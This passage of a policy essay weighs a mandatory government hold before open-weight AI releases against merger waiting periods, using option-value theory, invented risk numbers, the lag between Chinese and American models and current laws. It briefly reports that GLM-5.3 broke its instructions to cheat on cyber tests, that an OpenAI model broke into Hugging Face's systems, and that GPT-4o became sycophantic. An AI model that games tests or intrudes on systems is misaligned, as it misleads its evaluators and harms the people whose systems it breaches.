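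Developers also cannot take back the benefits of publishing a model's weights. People who had downloaded WizardLM-2 could keep using it after Microsoft withdrew it, while ChatGPT users had to accept both the GPT-4o update and its reversal. An old open model may lose most of its commercial value, but a researcher can still use it to repeat an experiment years later. With a hosted model, that is possible only while the company keeps the same version running.

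## Whether irreversibility makes the case for a pre-release hold stronger

A pre-release hold would make a developer notify a government of a new AI model and then wait before releasing it. The obvious argument for a hold is that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a court could at least order El Paso to sell a pipeline. But its strength also depends on what anyone could learn during the wait and whether somebody else would publish a similar model anyway.

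### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out a general theory of irreversible choices in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but development cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that postponing such a choice until people know more has a value of its own, called option value, even for an owner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, and also showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

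Suppose a new open-weight model has a 95 percent chance of being harmless, with a benefit of 10, and a 5 percent chance of causing a net loss of 100. Publishing it today is worth 4.5 on average (9.5 minus 5), so a developer that had to decide today should publish. Suppose also that a month of testing would catch half of all dangerous models. Publishing only if the model passes is worth 7 on average (9.5 minus 2.5), so waiting gains 2.5, minus any loss from the delay.

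The whole gain from the hold comes from the chance that the test will change the decision. If the developer would publish whatever the result, and nobody could stop it, holding the release for a month would gain nothing in this example. The case for a hold is also limited by Larry Epstein's (1980) finding that the prospect of better information does not always favor caution. Someone who expects to learn more and to be able to adjust in time may sensibly take a bigger risk now. This reasoning applies much better to a hosted model than to published weights.

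The theory also assumes that people learn more while they wait. But some faults appear only in use, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did in 2025, after the model had passed OpenAI's tests. A hold won't reveal faults of that kind if nobody uses the model during it.

### A simple test

The same reasoning gives a rough formula for mergers and models alike:

Value of a hold = p × d × L × (1 − r) × (1 − s) − c

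- p is the chance that the merger or release would do serious harm.
- d is the chance that the hold finds and prevents the harm.
- L is the size of the loss.
- r is the share of the loss that a later remedy would avert.
- s is the chance that an equivalent release causes the harm anyway.
- c is the cost of the delay.

The table uses invented numbers throughout, with p at 5 percent, d at 50 percent and L at 100.

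| Case | r | s | Value before subtracting c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 0.3 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Open weights, no equivalent release | 0.05 | 0 | 2.375 |
| Open weights, equivalent release likely | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Hosted model | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Irreversibility makes the hold about 36 percent more valuable when a merger and an open-weight release are otherwise alike. It cannot add much more, because merger remedies were poor to begin with. Even if no remedy could avert any of the harm from a model, the hold's value would rise only to 2.5. Elzinga's results suggest that merger remedies may avert less than the assumed 0.3 of the loss. If they averted only a tenth, the merger would score 2.25, almost the same as the open-weight release.

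An equivalent release can easily outweigh this advantage. Once s exceeds about 26 percent, the hold on open weights is worth less than the hold on the merger. Mergers seldom have this problem, because if the government stops one company from buying a competitor, any other company that tries will have to report its purchase too.

The difference between open weights and hosted models is 2.375, much larger than the 0.5 between open weights and mergers. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason for treating open weights more strictly than hosted models than for treating them more strictly than mergers.

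The formula treats its terms as independent, but they may be related. Testers are most likely to find dangers that people already understand, and those may also be the dangers that defenders can best handle after release. If so, d would be high mainly where r is also high, and the hold would be worth less than the formula implies.

### Permanent releases and temporary harm

Even though nobody can recall the copies, r isn't necessarily low, because it measures how much harm a remedy averts, and some remedies don't require any change to the model.

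For example, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, which Z.AI published in August 2026, could attack Firefox users by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to them. Each attack stops working on a computer once the update arrives. If such defenses averted half of the loss, r would be 0.5 and, with no equivalent release, the hold would be worth 1.25, less than the hold on the merger. Half may be too high, because Mozilla keeps publishing fixes and each one can give attackers another opportunity.

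The irreversibility of publishing a model's weights matters most when the harm the model could cause is also hard to reverse. If a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, no software update would protect people from the disease, and a vaccine might take too long.

### How likely the harm is, and how large

Most mergers and most models are harmless. In fiscal 2025, the two antitrust agencies acted against about 0.8 percent of reported mergers. If the chance of serious harm from an ordinary open-weight release were also 0.8 percent, the hold in the table's second row would be worth 0.38 instead of 2.375, and even a small loss from delay could cancel it.

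Supporters of a hold can reply that the possible loss is much larger. A bad merger may raise prices for years, while a very dangerous model might help someone kill many people. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, a hold could be worthwhile even if the chance of that loss were one in a thousand.

The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it would justify almost any delay if nobody had to defend the numbers. Merger enforcers can work from prices, market shares and decades of past cases. There is no comparable record of disasters caused by open-weight models, which is only weak evidence of safety because the models keep improving. A government that wants to hold a release should at least have to name the harm it fears and explain how the model would make that harm more likely. It could then exempt the many models, such as small translation models, for which it has no such explanation.

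### Whether tests can find the danger in weeks

Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 before releasing it, but outside researchers kept learning about the model for months afterward. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities on September 17. The Firefox research appeared at the end of October, at least eight weeks after Z.AI released the weights.

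A thirty-day hold might have been long enough for CAISI's assessment, which came between two and seven weeks after the release. It is harder to say whether the hold would have produced the Firefox result. Those researchers might have finished sooner with early access, but somebody first had to think of the experiment, and a deadline helps much less with that than with running existing tests.

Test scores can also mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes cyber tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions to get some of its answers, so a high score may exaggerate what a model can do. A low score may be just as misleading, as OpenAI's researchers admitted about gpt-oss.

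A hold would give the government one advantage over ordinary outside testers, because it could demand the weights, remove the safeguards as an attacker would, and test the result before anybody else had a copy. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before releasing it, so the method is practical, at least for a company with OpenAI's staff and equipment.

Sean Cairncross, the U.S. national cyber director, said a regulatory system would be out of date within 48 hours of completing whatever process created it, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute but a weaker one against a waiting period, because Congress could fix the length of the wait and let the testers change the tests, much as the FTC adjusts its size thresholds each year.

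### What would take the place of Section 7

If a hold uncovers a danger, someone must have the authority to stop the release. The waiting period for mergers works because Section 7 gives judges a standard for blocking harmful ones. Without a similar law for models, a hold would always end in release unless the developer changed its mind.

Congress could write a similar standard for AI. It might forbid a release whose effect "may be" to substantially increase people's ability to cause certain grave harms, compared with what they could already do. OpenAI asked much the same question about gpt-oss's biological abilities.

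Comparing each release only with existing models could miss a large risk that builds up over a series of releases, each adding a little. Congress had a similar worry about small acquisitions in 1950. But a rule as strict as the one the Supreme Court applied to Von's might stop almost every open-weight model that was better than the last one.

Judges would also have less evidence to weigh than in a merger case, where both sides can argue over sales figures. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". That may suit a voluntary program, but a company could hardly challenge a ban based on a test it was not allowed to see. The order's threshold also resembles the size limits in the 1976 Act rather than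 Section 7, because it identifies models for the government to examine without making any of them illegal to release.

Senate negotiators have discussed going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

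This would require the company to sue, whereas in merger cases the government has to go to court. The reported Senate draft is closer to the automatic stay that Congress dropped in 1976, but much would depend on who had to prove what in court, which could decide a close case. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Unlike a hold on buying a pipeline, a hold on publishing weights raises a First Amendment question. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that it protects weights too. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop publication in advance. A judge might treat weights differently because people cannot read them as they read source code, but a hold would probably face this challenge early.

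### Whether somebody else would publish it anyway

The leading open-weight models in late 2026 come from China, so an American hold would not apply to them. How much the hold could still achieve depends partly on how far apart the leading models are.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

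Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, when the higher-scoring Kimi model had been available to download for almost four weeks. A hold on Ergo would have delayed an American product while leaving a stronger Chinese one available. s would have been close to 1 unless Ergo had a dangerous ability that Kimi lacked, which a general index might not reveal.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger in computer security than it is overall. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a set of cyber tests, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute puts two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.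 The overall gap may not be shrinking. Studies listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The tests differ, so these figures do not form a single trend.

They do give a rough idea of how long an American hold could matter if an American company wanted to publish its best model. Suppose, to invent another number, that the harm from such a model would spread evenly over two years. If a Chinese developer published an equivalent after three months, stopping the American release would prevent an eighth of the harm. That puts s at 0.875 and reduces the value of the hold from 2.375 to 0.30. If the equivalent took seven months, the value would be 0.69.

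A delay of a few months may provide more than a proportional share of the benefit of a two-year delay if defenders use it well. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in the spring of 2026, it gave access only to selected partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later with similar abilities. In between, according to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic is describing the success of its own program, and finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. Still, the example shows that people can use a delay for something besides testing the model.

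An open-weight model can still cause harm when a closed model has the same ability, because people running their own copy can avoid a hosted service's controls. The important alternative when estimating s is another open-weight model, or a closed one with very weak controls.

Supporters of a hold can also object that s depends on what governments do. If every government rejects a hold because it expects foreign developers to publish anyway, that expectation will come true. A hold in both China and the United States might reduce s from 0.6 to 0.1 and raise the value in the table from 0.95 to about 2.14. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so an agreement could start with few participants. But the Chinese companies have built much of their business on open weights, and each government would have to trust the other to hold back its own developers.

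Without an agreement, the United States can do little about Chinese releases. Some American officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would have given up most of the models' benefits while leaving foreign criminals free to download them.

### When delay becomes prohibition

Treasury Secretary Simon objected that a lawful deal might not survive the wait imposed by the merger bill. A hold could do the same to an AI model, which loses value as better ones appear. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights. A thirty-day hold would have widened the gap to 94 days, and a ninety-day hold to 154.

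The White House first proposed up to ninety days for government review of new AI models, then postponed signing the executive order over fears about American competitiveness and cut the period to thirty days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

But Simon's point is weaker for models than it was for mergers, because no seller or lender can back out during the wait. A developer still has its model after thirty days, and if the hold applies only to the weights, it can sell hosted access in the meantime. The burden would be heavier for a university or small company without the servers to host a model for the public. Hosted access is also a poor substitute for a developer that mainly wants others to study and alter its model.

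Users, including people who defend computer systems, would also lose something. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an open-weight Chinese model helped contain an OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A ban on such models could have prevented that help, but a month-long hold would have done so only if the attack had happened during that month.

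A hold also loses the benefits of harmless models that fail the test. In the earlier example, each harmless model brought a benefit of 10. If the testers wrongly stopped a tenth of them for good, the average loss would be 0.95, exactly enough to cancel the value of a hold on open weights when s is 0.6. This calculation slightly understates the hold's value, because if another developer is likely to publish an equivalent model that causes the harm anyway, that model will probably supply much of the benefit too.

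Extensions would need a firm limit because, as Hutchinson argued in 1976, officials who can keep restarting a waiting period can forbid things without admitting it. Fine-tuned versions would need some sort of exemption, since people post altered copies of popular models all the time. A month's wait for each one would stop most of that work without making anybody safer, because the original would already be public. A version with a large new ability might be worth examining, but somebody would have to notice the ability first.

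### The argument over open weights since 2024

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It concluded that the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later, so the government should monitor the risks and prepare to act. That month Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts only 71 days behind the closed models. An American hold would then have covered one of the best open-weight models in the world, so it could have achieved more in 2024 than in 2026.

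The dispute became much sharper in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. As officials considered how to respond, Nvidia organized an industry letter supporting open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both signed it. Masnick (2026) writes on Techdirt that OpenAI and Google had not signed at first but joined within days, which left Anthropic as the main absentee.

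Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never wanted a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he also wanted compulsory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. The same article quotes Harry Godfrey, whose association represents almost 200 start-ups, calling a ban "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies. Godfrey was talking about a ban, and a hold on new models would not take away the ones those companies already use.

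According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, Amodei also proposed tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both would lower s in the formula by making it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. Masnick was unimpressed and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

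Everyone in this argument has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no weights, so strict rules for open models could help its business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they do not make either side wrong.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment and required pre-deployment evaluations among the company's requests. Making these requests is compatible with signing the letter, provided the rules apply only to dangerous abilities and treat open and closed models alike.

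Members of Congress were also moving in the other direction. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The bill could make Americans more careful in choosing models, but it would not delay any release.

### What the rules require before release

American federal policy relies on cooperation. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers offer the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to thirty days before giving them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This period does not necessarily come before public release. The order states that it does not authorize any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

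In August 2026, the White House told the main AI companies how the reviews would work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that they would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, although officials might review open-weight models later if those models' abilities improved sharply. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) also reports the exemption, and Guancha, citing Bloomberg, says it extends to Chinese open-weight models. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) notes that the White House had no plans to publish the details, so these accounts depend on people who knew about the meeting.

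If irreversibility were all that mattered, it would be backwards for the government to review closed models, which developers can withdraw, and exempt open-weight models, which they can't. The exemption makes more sense if the most capable models are the most likely to be dangerous, because closed models are several months ahead. It will be harder to defend if that gap closes.

Other governments have passed laws with compulsory duties, but these laws, as enacted, do not impose a fixed wait before a developer publishes weights.

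| Place | Main duty around release | Fixed wait for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None; voluntary review of some closed models | No |
| California, law of 2025 | Publish a report on the model by the time of release | No |
| European Union, AI Act of 2024 | Notify the European Commission of the most powerful models, assess them and reduce serious risks | No |
| China, rules of 2023 | Complete a security assessment and register certain services before offering them to the public | No |

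California's law applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and it places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so it might replace California's.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk above a set threshold of training computation, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it. A developer can reach the threshold during training, so the notice may arrive well before release, but the Commission is not guaranteed a particular number of days between the two.

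China's rules come closest to requiring permission. Companies must satisfy regulators before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and much of the review concerns political and other forbidden content. But the rules govern services, and posting weights on a foreign website is not obviously a service to the Chinese public.

### Alternatives to a general hold

A developer can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It met that date. For twelve days, people could use the model while Moonshot could still change it or withhold the weights.

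Requiring a period of hosted access before the weights are released addresses the main weakness of an ordinary hold, because people can discover faults by using the model, as they did with GPT-4o. It is also less of a burden, since users get most of the benefits immediately and the developer can charge for access. A thirty-day requirement would have delayed Moonshot's release of the weights by only eighteen days.

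Hosted use will not reveal everything. Criminals may behave well on a server that keeps records and wait for the weights before carrying out their plans. Customers usually cannot remove a hosted model's safeguards, so the developer would still need to let some testers retrain it. A public promise to release the weights on a certain date also pressures the developer to ignore bad news.

Requiring notice without a hold would be even less of a burden. A government that knew a model was coming could warn software companies and hospitals to prepare, even if it could not stop the release. That is a better use of notice than the FTC's in the early 1970s, when it mostly needed time to build a legal case. But if officials found something alarming the day before release, they could only try to persuade the developer not to release the model, whereas the government could still sue after a merger closed.

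The last option is a compulsory hold for only the most capable models. This would raise p, the chance that a model in the program is dangerous, and spare most developers any delay. It would work best if it counted only abilities that existing open-weight models lack, because s is lowest in those cases. By that standard, an American hold would rarely apply while Chinese open models stay ahead, but it would apply if an American company decided to publish a model as capable as its best closed one.

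A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be about as clear as the 1976 Act's size limits, but it would predict danger poorly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation. Capability is a better predictor but much harder to measure. A developer might not know that its model exceeded a capability threshold until the government had tested it, so Congress would probably have to require more developers to give notice than to delay release.

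The penalty would also need to be different. The daily fines in the 1976 Act give a company a reason to correct a violation. But a developer that published weights too early could not end the violation by taking the files down, so a fine for early release would have to be large from the start.
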